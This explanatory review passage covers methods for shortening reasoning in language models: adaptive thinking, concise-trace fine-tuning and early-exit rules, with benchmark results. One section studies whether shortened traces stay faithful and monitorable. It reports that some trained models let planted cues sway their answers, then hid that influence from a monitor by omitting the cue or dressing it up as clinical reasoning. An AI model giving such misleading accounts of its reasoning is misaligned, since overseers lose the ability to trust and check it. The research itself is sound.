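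Olmo3-7B hardly responded to its budget and lost more than 20 points at every setting. This may be a failure of the particular training run. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on about 2,200 problems, while the original L1 training used 40,000.

### Learning when to think

Reasoning models can also skip the long chain of thought and write only a short worked solution. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making DeepSeek's 7B model end its reasoning at once. On the three easiest of the five levels of MATH500, the model was about as accurate as when it reasoned at length. Long reasoning clearly helped only on harder problems.

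AdaptThink trains the model to make this choice itself, with the following advantage:

advantage = correctness − original model's accuracy on the question + δ if the model skipped the reasoning

The bonus δ, usually 0.05, is the loss of accuracy that the developer will accept for a short answer. Suppose the original model solves a question 90% of the time, and so does the model in training when it reasons. If the model in training solves it 88% of the time without reasoning, skipping the reasoning has an average advantage of +0.03 and reasoning has 0, so training favours skipping. If it solves the question only 40% of the time without reasoning, skipping has an average advantage of −0.45, so training favours reasoning.

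This signal is useless if the model never tries one of the options, and early in training a reasoning model almost never skips its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore make half of the training attempts skip it and start the other half with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright". They keep this split throughout training so the model can't start using only one mode before it has learned how well the other works.

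Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, found a different kind of collapse. They first fine-tuned a 1.5B model on pairs of long and short answers, each beginning with a control token that marks it as long or short. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, slightly less for a correct long answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. With plain GRPO, long answers almost disappeared within 120 steps, even on hard questions.

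The collapse happened because GRPO gives each token a training weight of one divided by the length of the answer. The model chooses its mode with a single control token, which has about a twentieth of the weight in a 10,000-token answer that it has in a 500-token answer. The model therefore learned much faster from short answers than from long ones. Fang and colleagues gave the control token a fixed weight of 1/1,000, and the collapse stopped. With a much higher weight, the model chose a mode too early, before its short answers had time to improve.

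Both methods started from DeepSeek's 1.5B model. The next table gives accuracy, average length, and the share of questions on which the trained model reasoned at length. The starting figures differ because the two evaluations used different settings.

| Test | AdaptThink: before → after | Reasoned at length | Thinkless: before → after | Reasoned at length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0%, 978 tokens → 83.1%, 480 | 13% | 83.5%, 1,919 → 84.2%, 624 | 13% |
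| MATH500 | 80.6%, 4,887 → 82.0%, 1,782 | 23% | 86.1%, 5,675 → 81.8%, 2,555 | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 12,073 → 31.0%, 6,679 | 60% | 28.0%, 18,063 → 27.3%, 7,099 | 100% |

Both models reasoned more often on harder tests, as intended. Thinkless lost four points on MATH500, but much of that loss may come from the initial fine-tuning, which had already lowered accuracy by two to three points. On AIME it always reasoned at length but used less than half as many tokens, so training had also shortened the long answers.

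AdaptThink's gains look smaller when compared with the same training without a bonus for skipping reasoning. Without the bonus (δ = 0), average accuracy on the three tests rose by 5.5 points, compared with 2.4 at δ = 0.05. The bonus therefore reduced the accuracy gain by about three points, but it cut average length by 53% instead of 33%. Raising δ to 0.1 led to underthinking, as the model skipped its reasoning on 84% of AIME questions and scored 26.7%, lower than before training.

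Zhang and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but the 7B model also skipped its reasoning on 16% of MMLU questions. It wrote 32% less overall, and its accuracy was almost unchanged at 63.6%.

### Which questions need more tokens

Several methods assume that harder questions should get more tokens. DAST sets each question's token budget according to its difficulty, and ALP applies a stronger length penalty to questions that the model solves more often. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled 64 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH500 and compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

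Answer length affected accuracy mainly on questions that the model solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts. On those questions, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers, and fell when answers were shorter or longer than that.

This pattern arises partly because a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong can't show any effect of length, and most of the easy questions were of that kind. Long traces may also be a symptom of failing attempts. Still, the comparison gives little reason to spend extra tokens on a question just because the model usually fails it.

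He and colleagues then trained the models with a reward of correctness minus length as a fraction of the 6,144-token maximum. The models improved on many questions in the 25% to 50% range as their traces became shorter. Ordinary reinforcement learning could have caused some of that improvement, but training with the opposite reward, which rewarded length, had mixed effects on the same range.

The reward for brevity affected each model differently. The 1.7B model's answers collapsed in length after about 35 steps, and its accuracy fell too. The 4B model's answers became shorter at first and then longer again. Its correct answers kept shrinking while its wrong ones grew, and fewer attempts reached a readable final answer. He et al. suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, but didn't test this directly. The 8B model stayed fairly stable, with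 only a modest rebound in length.

Rewarding longer traces worked no better. Traces grew towards the limit, and the share of attempts that reached an answer fell to around 35–40% in the smallest and largest models. Accuracy among finished attempts barely changed. Phrases associated with revisiting earlier reasoning became more common, which suggests that the models were making their traces longer by repeating themselves.

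CARE, the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, sets the direction of the length reward separately for each question. It sorts the 16 sampled answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward favours whichever half is more accurate and ignores length if they tie. The halves always tie when all the answers are right or all are wrong, so GRPO can't magnify small differences in length within those groups.

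On four mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 57.4% with 6,907 tokens, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens for an outcome reward alone, and 54.9% and 7,389 tokens for ALP. But the signal for any single question is noisy. When He and colleagues used 8 of the 16 answers, they recovered the direction in only about three quarters of the cases where all 16 gave one.

### Avoiding both faults in one model

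A model that chooses well should be brief on easy questions and thorough where that improves the answer. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models for both. Half of the benchmark consists of simple questions from 72 subject areas, and the other half consists of 11 demanding reasoning tasks and some harder mathematics. Scores depend on both whether the model is right and how much it thinks.

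None of the 33 models avoided both faults. Reasoning models often spent hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without becoming more accurate, while models without long reasoning thought too little about the hard ones. These results date from August 2025, so they don't cover the models now in use.

In mathematics, AdaptThink's 7B model shows that a single model can come much closer to using long reasoning only when a question needs it. It skipped long reasoning on 99.6% of GSM8K questions and only 6.3% of AIME questions, and it was more accurate on both than before training. MMLU is a weaker test, because five sixths of the model's answers still included long reasoning and we don't know how many needed it.

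### Whether shortened traces still explain the answer

People who oversee a model can read its traces to see how it reached an answer, but shortening the traces might remove the part that mattered. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. For each model, they used ThinkPrune, the within-group penalty, and L1 at three budgets, then compared the 15 resulting settings with the original models.

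They first measured faithfulness, meaning how well a trace for one case helps an observer predict the model's answer in a similar case. For example, the model judges whether a patient has diabetes, and three other models predict its verdict on a second patient, once without the trace for the first patient and once with it. The score is the gain in their accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. Over seven sets of such tasks, the original Olmo3-7B's traces raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 13.7 of a possible 35.8 points, or a score of 38%.

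Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 lowered it to about 21% on Olmo3-7B, and the within-group penalty lowered it from 33% to 23% on Qwen3-4B. But on Qwen3-8B, the same penalty raised faithfulness from 30% to 33% while shortening traces by 65%. ThinkPrune did not reduce faithfulness on Qwen3-8B or Olmo3-7B, where it shortened traces by 42% and 29%.

The main cause was that the models had become less consistent. If a model answers the same question differently across attempts, no trace can make its answers fully predictable. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and more weakly with changes in length (0.46). Consistency here measures agreement between answers, whether right or wrong, so it differs from error-incoherence.

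On the diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a 1,000-token budget, it answered yes in about half of its attempts for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still cited glucose as the main factor in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its faithfulness score on this task fell from 77% to 12%. L1 training also lowered its MATH500 score by more than 20 points, so general damage from the training may explain the drop in faithfulness better than the shorter traces do.

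The second measure, monitorability, is whether someone reading only the trace can tell that a planted cue changed the answer. In one test, the cue was information about the user's views, which might lead the model to agree with them. In the other, it was a sentence added to a medical question, stating that most colleagues, or most diagnoses, favoured a particular wrong option. The score, from 0 to 1, was based on how well another language model detected the cue's influence when reading the traces.

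Traces up to 70% shorter still revealed the influence of the user's views, and no setting's score fell by more than 0.08. On the medical questions, most settings also lost 0.1 or less. L1 with a 512-token budget was the exception, losing more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, its score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The cue's influence became harder to see in the traces in two ways. On Qwen3-8B, the monitor classified the trace as ignoring the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on clinical grounds. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

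The medical cues also swayed some of the trained models more than the originals. After training with the within-group penalty, the claim about the most frequent diagnosis raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the wrong option by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 before training. None of these experiments involved long, multi-step tasks, where a hidden influence could do more damage. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried such tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete them reliably enough to test.

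## Fine-tuning on concise reasoning

Developers can also shorten a model's reasoning without a length reward, by using supervised fine-tuning to train it on short traces. This makes each token of an example answer more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. How well it works depends heavily on the source of the short traces, and the most convenient source is the model itself.

### Training on the shortest correct answer

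Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked with five small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. These were ordinary language models that wrote a few hundred tokens per answer, not reasoning models. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Sample 16 answers to every training question (7,473 questions from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from).
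2. Keep the shortest correct answer to each question, and drop the question if all 16 answers are wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on the answers that remain, going through them once.

For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the sampling took an hour on one GPU and the fine-tuning less than two and a half minutes.

Answers became about 12% shorter on average. The saving grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so Munkhbat and colleagues also used a prompt containing eight brief worked examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They sampled another 16 answers with this prompt and kept the shortest correct answer of all 32. Fine-tuning on the selected answers cut length by 30% on average, and the trained model no longer needed the examples in its prompt. The table gives averages over the five models.

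| Source of the training answers | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.1%, 242 tokens | 46.4%, 480 tokens |
| Shortest of 16 own answers | 77.1%, 214 | 47.6%, 433 |
| Shortest of 32, half of them prompted with brief examples | 75.9%, 153 | 47.4%, 364 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4%, 156 | 40.4%, 400 |
| People | 65.7%, 128 | 33.9%, 244 |

The models' own answers were clearly better training data than GPT-4o's on MATH500, where training on GPT-4o's answers lowered accuracy by six points and saved fewer tokens. On GSM8K, the two sources worked about equally well.

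### What the model could already do

In the basic procedure, the model generated every answer before fine-tuning, so it could already solve those questions briefly. For example, 8.37% of DeepSeekMath-7B's correct GSM8K solutions used less than half its average number of tokens. Fine-tuning made such answers more frequent, and did so more reliably than prompting. Adding "be concise" to the prompt shortened GSM8K answers by 12% on average but hardly affected the two models specialised in mathematics.

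This supports the view that wordiness is a habit that a little training can change. But one short correct answer doesn't show that the model is usually right when it answers that question briefly. Suppose that 14 of the 16 samples are careful solutions, each with an 80% chance of being right, and two are quick guesses, each with a 20% chance. Guesses then make up only about 3% of the correct answers. But there is a 36% chance that at least one guess is right, and because guesses are shorter, a correct one is always selected. Over many such questions, about a third of the training examples would be lucky guesses. Fine-tuning leaves out the failed guesses, whereas reinforcement learning gives them a low reward.

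The selection also favours easy questions. With 16 samples, a question the model solves half the time almost always enters the training set. One it solves 5% of the time enters in 56% of cases, and one it solves 1% of the time enters in only 15%. Keeping one answer per question limits this bias, because easy questions can't supply several answers each. When Munkhbat and colleagues instead picked the shortest answers from all questions pooled together, the models kept 96% of their original accuracy, compared with 99% when each question supplied one answer. Gemma-2-2B kept only 76%, compared with 91%.

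The models trained with the prompted examples still adjusted the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. They cut 20% to 40% of their tokens on the two easiest levels of MATH and less on harder ones.

### Pairs of short and long answers

Results on a reasoning model were weaker. Chen and colleagues had tried the same idea on QwQ-32B-Preview in 2024, sampling ten answers per question. The shortest correct answers averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. Fine-tuning on the shortest hardly shortened the model's output on MATH500, which went from 2,408 tokens to 2,360.

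Preference training shortened answers more than plain fine-tuning did. It takes a pair of answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. With the shortest correct answer preferred and the longest rejected, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reduced the average to 1,930 tokens, and SimPO, a similar method, reduced it to 1,872. This is probably because preference training also makes long answers less probable, while plain fine-tuning only reinforces short answers that the model was already fairly likely to produce.

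The larger saving came from trimming the preferred answers. Cutting each one off after its first correct solution reduced output to 1,016 tokens, but accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. Keeping one more solution as a check reduced output to 1,331 tokens, with 92.8% accuracy. That is a 45% cut, slightly less than the 48.6% given in the paper's introduction. On AIME 2024, the same model used 5,155 tokens instead of 9,481 and answered one fewer of the 30 questions correctly.

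The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes several methods Moonshot AI tried for shortening its model's reasoning. The company sampled eight answers per question and used the shortest correct one both for fine-tuning and as the preferred answer in DPO. It also merged the weights of a long-reasoning model with those of a short-reasoning one, and ran reinforcement learning with a length penalty. The short-reasoning version of Kimi k1.5 scored 94.6 on MATH500, close to the long version's 96.2, but 60.8 on AIME against 77.5. Much of the long reasoning on AIME, the harder test, evidently helped the model reach correct answers.

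### Deleting the less important words

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) shortens traces by removing individual tokens. A small language model trained on labels from GPT-4 scores the importance of each token in a correct trace, and the method deletes the lowest-scoring ones. This mostly keeps numbers and equations and removes words such as "so" and "since". The share of tokens to keep is chosen at random between 50% and 100% for each training example and written after the question, so a user can later choose how much to compress the reasoning.

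After this training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used 181 tokens on GSM8K instead of 313 and lost less than 0.4 points of accuracy. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost more, falling from 86.2% to 78.2% on GSM8K with the setting at 50%.

TokenSkip removes words within reasoning steps but leaves the number of steps unchanged. It therefore reduces wordiness but doesn't stop a model from solving the same sum thirteen times. Xia and colleagues didn't test it on models with long reasoning. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, the accuracy of DeepSeek's 1.5B model across five mathematics tests fell from 59.0% to 28.7%, and its answers nearly doubled in length, from 10,178 to 19,378 tokens. The 7B model also became less accurate and wrote more. This may be because the clipped text is unlike anything the model would write itself, and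 the resulting errors accumulate over thousands of tokens.

### Traces rewritten by another model

A stronger model can write or rewrite the short traces, as GPT-4o did for Munkhbat and colleagues. The usual explanation for the loss of accuracy is that the student learns to continue reasoning it would not have produced, but has to continue its own when it answers questions. *CRISP* (2026) adds that a model trained on reasoning from another source forgets its own. It instead has the model learn from its own behaviour when told to be concise, which also requires no answer key. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the stronger model but has it compress traces that the student wrote.

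Fine-tuning a reasoning model on very short answers can make it less accurate. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), it reduced a model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and sharply shortened its responses.

Even a model's own text can be unsuitable for fine-tuning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had DeepSeek's 7B model solve problems with a correct solution in the prompt. On 100 hard problems, including the solution shortened the model's answers from 13,054 tokens to 1,873 and reduced words such as "wait" and "maybe" from 183 per answer to 9. They then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct answers written with the solution in the prompt or 800 written without it.

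| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Written without help, about 12,000 tokens | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view, about 2,000 tokens | 20.2% | 65.5% |

All the training answers were correct and came from the same model, but the short ones were short because the model had been guided toward the solution, as it won't be on a new problem. Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of expressions of uncertainty, which can prompt a model to reconsider a bad start. The guided answers also left out most of the search for a solution, so this comparison alone can't show which omission caused the damage. It does show that training a model on its own short, correct traces is safe only if the model wrote them under the conditions it will later face.

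### What happens on unfamiliar tasks

These training sets are all mainly mathematics. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the brevity carries over to other subjects. They fine-tuned DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B models on 5,000 of the models' own outputs, with everything after the first correct solution removed. For comparison, they trained the same models with two reinforcement learning methods, ThinkPrune and their own LC-R1. LC-R1 rewards short correct answers, gives a bonus for ending the reasoning once the answer appears, and penalises ending it sooner.

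Besides mathematics, they used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Model and training | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 92.6%, 3,832 tokens | 46.6%, 6,508 tokens | 68.8%, 8,878 tokens |
| 7B, fine-tuned on trimmed traces | 90.2%, 2,497 | 39.8%, 8,217 | 67.3%, 8,739 |
| 7B, ThinkPrune | 93.1%, 3,253 | 50.3%, 6,508 | 67.8%, 7,180 |
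| 7B, LC-R1 | 90.4%, 1,568 | 47.2%, 4,604 | 69.0%, 6,059 |
| 1.5B, original | 83.7%, 4,869 | 34.5%, 8,516 | 43.1%, 10,120 |
| 1.5B, fine-tuned on trimmed traces | 81.4%, 3,045 | 22.4%, 10,217 | 39.8%, 10,597 |
| 1.5B, ThinkPrune | 84.5%, 3,518 | 33.6%, 5,576 | 42.7%, 7,226 |
| 1.5B, LC-R1 | 82.5%, 2,233 | 33.6%, 4,489 | 42.4%, 5,722 |

On science questions, the fine-tuned models became less accurate and wrote more, so the training had not taught them to be brief in general. The 1.5B model scored 22.4%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Many of its attempts probably hit the 16,384-token limit or ended without a readable answer.

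Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning collapses on unfamiliar benchmarks is too strong for LiveCodeBench, where the 7B model lost only 1.5 points. That score can hide some damage, though, because it counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Adding preference training (DPO) to the fine-tuned models lowered their GPQA scores further, to 37.2% and 19.8%.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The fine-tuning data was fixed in advance and contained only successes, whereas reinforcement learning scores new attempts, including failures, as the model changes. Zhao and colleagues provide evidence that the freshness of the data matters most, at least in mathematics. They start from the basic rule of reinforcement learning:

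update = average of (reward × gradient of the answer's log-probability)

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer below a length limit and 0 otherwise, only the short correct answers contribute to the update. This makes it the same as fine-tuning on those answers, provided they come from the current model. Zhao and colleagues therefore sample new answers throughout training and fine-tune on all that pass the filter. A lucky guess still passes the filter, but it no longer displaces careful solutions that are also under the limit.

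On five mathematics tests, this cut the 1.5B model's answers from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The 7B model's answers fell from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, and its accuracy from 73.3% to 72.8%. With ThinkPrune, which uses reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 69.7% using 4,188 tokens. So fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning when the examples are updated as the model changes. Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't contradict the GPQA result.

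Training can also fail when the model writes its own answers. Kim and colleagues tried a method in which the model does this but learns to match the predictions it would make with the solution in view. With this method, DeepSeek's 7B model lost about 40% of its accuracy on AIME 2024, while ordinary GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. GRPO had no length penalty here and made the answers slightly longer, so the experiment did not compare two ways of shortening them. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026) found a similar weakness in two methods of this kind, whose gains did not consistently extend to unseen problems across code, science, tool use and mathematics.

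Reinforcement learning for brevity has generalized better across subjects. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that training on mathematics alone also shortened answers in programming, instruction following and general knowledge without reducing accuracy. Developers can also combine the two approaches. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), fine-tuning on selected or reformatted traces, followed by reinforcement learning with a length penalty, shortened Qwen3-8B's answers by 28% and Qwen3-32B's by 40%, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 points.

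Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, offer a possible reason why the second stage helps. They fine-tuned small models on chains of arithmetic operations, using traces that merged every two operations into one step. The models could then solve much longer chains, but only those with an even number of operations. On odd-numbered chains, which require one operation on its own, they scored close to chance. They learned to split the merged steps through GRPO on short odd-numbered chains with an outcome reward. Their responses grew sharply longer when the reward began to rise and then shrank again, possibly because the models had to spell the steps out before they could safely shorten them. The task is artificial and involves no searching or backtracking, so this result can't by itself explain the failures on science questions.

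## Stopping early, and correct answers lost by reasoning on

Early exit uses a rule or a learned signal to end a model's reasoning during use, before the model would stop on its own. Unlike length penalties, budgets and fine-tuning, it does not change the model's weights. Many exit rules depend on the answer the model would give if it stopped now, which researchers find with a forced-answer probe. The same probe can show that a model had the correct answer and lost it by continuing to reason.

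### The forced-answer probe

The probe has three steps:

1. Cut the trace at some point and keep the part before the cut, known as a prefix.
2. Add the marker that normally closes the thinking section, usually with a short prompt such as "Final Answer:".
3. Let the model complete the text, and read its answer.

Researchers repeat this at many points to follow how the answer changes. Each probe works on a copy of the text, so it doesn't affect the reasoning that follows. They use the same procedure to estimate how much of a trace is redundant.

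The probe's main weakness is that it gets an answer even when the model hasn't settled on one. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, probed the same prefixes with two wordings. In the first tenth of a trace, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end. Both wordings produced correct answers about equally often, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to one being worse. An early forced answer can therefore depend as much on how the researcher asks as on the reasoning so far.

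### Stopping when the answer stops changing

The crudest exit rule needs no probe. It stops the model as soon as two consecutive steps end on the same number. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* describes a test of this rule on 450 of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at MATH500 problems. The average trace shrank by 68%, from 1,369 words to 432, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. DeepSeek-R1 often restates an intermediate result before it does the final calculation. If it found a radius of 6 and repeated that number before calculating the area, the rule would stop it at 6.

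A more careful rule probes the model at regular intervals and stops when several forced answers in a row agree. Dynasor, a well-known version, requires three. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, tested it with three models and found that it hardly reduced accuracy but saved only 7% to 16% of the tokens. When Mo and colleagues ran code from the Dynasor project at its default settings, it saved 77% to 90% of the tokens, but accuracy fell by 56 to 70 points. Both versions wait for three equal answers, so the outcome probably depends heavily on details such as the interval between probes.

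Mo and colleagues then checked whether better settings could make the idea work. They tried 3,520 variants, which differed in how many recent answers they compared, how many of those had to agree, how often they probed and how early they could stop. They replayed each variant on stored traces from two models and three mathematics tests, and counted the tokens the probes used. Before looking at the results, they set three standards. The strictest allowed a loss of one point of accuracy and required a saving of 10%, and the loosest allowed 3.5 points and required 30%. No variant met any of them. The most accurate variant that saved 10% of the tokens lost 2.7 points, and the most accurate one that saved 30% lost 11.8.

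The rules fail because models often correct themselves after giving the same wrong answer many times. Even a rule that waited for 12 equal answers in a row, and saved 32% of the tokens, made 216 stops at an answer that the model would later have dropped:

- In 155 cases, the model would have gone on to replace a wrong answer with the right one.
- In 45 cases, it would have replaced one wrong answer with another.
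- In 16 cases, it would have replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

These counts leave out traces that ran into the token limit. Counting those traces as wrong raises the number of correct answers saved by stopping from 16 to 57, still far below 155. So when a model changed an answer that had stayed the same for a long time, continuing helped much more often than it hurt.

### Stopping when the model is confident

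Yang and colleagues propose a rule called DEER, which uses the model's confidence in its answer instead of repetition:

1. Wait until the model writes "Wait", a word that often introduces a check or a new approach.
2. Replace that word with a prompt for the final answer, and let the model write a trial answer.
3. Calculate the model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the trial answer.
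4. If the confidence is above 0.95, end the reasoning and let the model write its conclusion. Otherwise, discard the trial answer and let the reasoning continue.

The confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a trial answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80, the confidence is 0.92 and the model continues. If the last probability later rises to 0.97, the confidence is 0.98 and the model stops.

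The table compares DEER with Dynasor, averaged over four mathematics tests and the science test GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Full reasoning | Dynasor | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B model | 64.2% | 68.2%, 16.3% fewer tokens | 69.2%, 38.5% fewer |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.8% | 83.6%, 13.7% fewer | 83.7%, 42.9% fewer |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.1%, 7.0% fewer | 84.0%, 19.1% fewer |

The savings on QwQ-32B are smaller partly because the model sometimes kept reasoning after the marker that should have ended its thinking.

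Some of the accuracy gains probably came from letting the model answer before it hit the token limit, rather than from preventing overthinking that would have lost a correct answer. With full reasoning, DeepSeek's 7B model scored only 23.7% on GPQA-Diamond in this experiment, below the 25% expected from guessing, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured 46.6% for the same model. Many of the attempts in this experiment may have run out of tokens before reaching an answer. Yang and colleagues also found that DEER raised accuracy more when the token limit was tighter, which fits this explanation.

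DEER also did well in Mo and colleagues' stricter comparison. It met all three of their standards, and with one threshold it used 28.2% fewer tokens, including those for trial answers, while losing 0.33 points of accuracy. To find out why, they swapped its parts with those of the agreement rules. With accuracy losses limited to one point, agreement could save 0.2% of the tokens when checked at regular intervals and 3.9% when checked at DEER's stopping points. Confidence could save 13.9% at regular intervals and 28.3% at DEER's stopping points. Choosing better moments to check therefore helps, but most of the advantage comes from using confidence.

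Confidence can also mislead. Qwen3 models were overconfident, so for them DEER also requires the model to close its thinking section by itself after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes a test of each condition alone on MATH500, in which waiting for the model to close the section gave higher accuracy than relying on the confidence score.

### Predicting correctness from internal activations

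A third type of rule uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a small classifier to predict from these activations whether an interim answer is correct. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model mark the answer in each part as right or wrong. The classifier learned to predict those marks from the activations at the end of each part.

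They tested it as an exit rule on MATH problems with an 8B model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Stopping once the classifier gave an answer at least an 85% chance of being correct saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold saved 19% without lowering accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of interim answers was clearly worse, with 82.5% accuracy, while the classifier reached 87.4% with the same number of tokens.

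The classifier transfers poorly between subjects. When trained and tested on MATH, it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. When trained on the easier GSM8K, it did so 80% of the time on MATH but only 56% of the time on logic puzzles, compared with 67% for a classifier trained on the puzzles.

Models' activations evidently contain some information about whether their interim answers are correct, but the models keep reasoning anyway. This fits the view that wasted tokens come from training, because an outcome reward gives models no incentive to use that information to stop. The classifier worked much worse on a similar model that hadn't been trained in long reasoning, so the training that produces the waste may also produce the information needed to avoid it. However, the classifier learned to interpret the activations from thousands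 of labelled answers, so its success doesn't show that the model could make the same judgement without further training.

No type of stopping rule is best everywhere. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compares a trained classifier with simpler rules across 18 combinations of task and model. In Mo and colleagues' summary, the classifier did best on free-form mathematics, and calibrated confidence did best on multiple-choice questions. On the hardest tests, no rule could greatly shorten reasoning while guaranteeing a limit on lost correct answers.

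### Exit rules on other models

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten exit methods on five small open models from 2025 and 2026. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics and science. Thought Calibration and Terminator use activations, and the researchers trained both on mathematics problems. PUMA, from *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, stops only if a detector finds that recent steps repeat earlier ones and a further check then finds that the answer is stable.

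| Method | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| DEER | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| PUMA | 56.4% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| Dynasor | 56.3% | 70.9% | 51.9% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Thought Calibration | 49.3% | 66.1% | 30.8% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
| Terminator | 30.2% | 45.0% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 28.6% |
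| Best budget in hindsight | 70.1% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 85.8% |

In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, DEER lost between 1.7 and 11.6 points of accuracy, much more than in the one by Mo and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues used the default settings and included science questions, whereas Mo and colleagues tried 14 thresholds and tested only mathematics. A threshold that suits one model may therefore stop another too soon. The two classifiers lost far more accuracy than DEER, which fits the poor transfer that Zhang and colleagues found. One rule based on uncertainty statistics kept full accuracy on every model, but it hardly differed from letting the models finish.

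DEER's effect on programming accuracy also differs between models. It cut the output of DeepSeek's 7B model by 80% on three programming tests, and average accuracy stayed at about 48%. But on LiveCodeBench, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 53.0% to 44.5%.

The last row of the table shows what a perfect choice of reasoning budget could achieve. For each question, this method uses the answer key to pick the shortest of several preset budgets that leads to a correct answer. It beats full reasoning by 6 to 11 points, so the models sometimes answer correctly with less reasoning and wrongly with more.

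### An exit rule that knows the answer

Caldarella and colleagues tested how much a model could gain by stopping at the best possible point. They split each trace into steps at its line breaks and ran the forced-answer probe before any reasoning and after every step. An oracle, a rule with access to the answer key, then stopped each trace at the first correct answer. Most of their experiments used models that reason about images, but they also tested two models on text alone. The table gives accuracy and the average number of steps.

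| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8%, 125.5 steps | 77.9%, 28.9 steps |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3%, 372.5 | 91.7%, 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4%, 177.1 | 84.7%, 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9%, 514.2 | 72.2%, 144.9 |

The oracle's accuracy gain equals the harmful overthinking rate, because the oracle corrects the model's final answer on exactly the questions where the model reached a correct answer and then lost it. On GPQA, for example, 22.1% of Qwen3's traces lose a correct answer, so the oracle raises its accuracy by 22.1 points.

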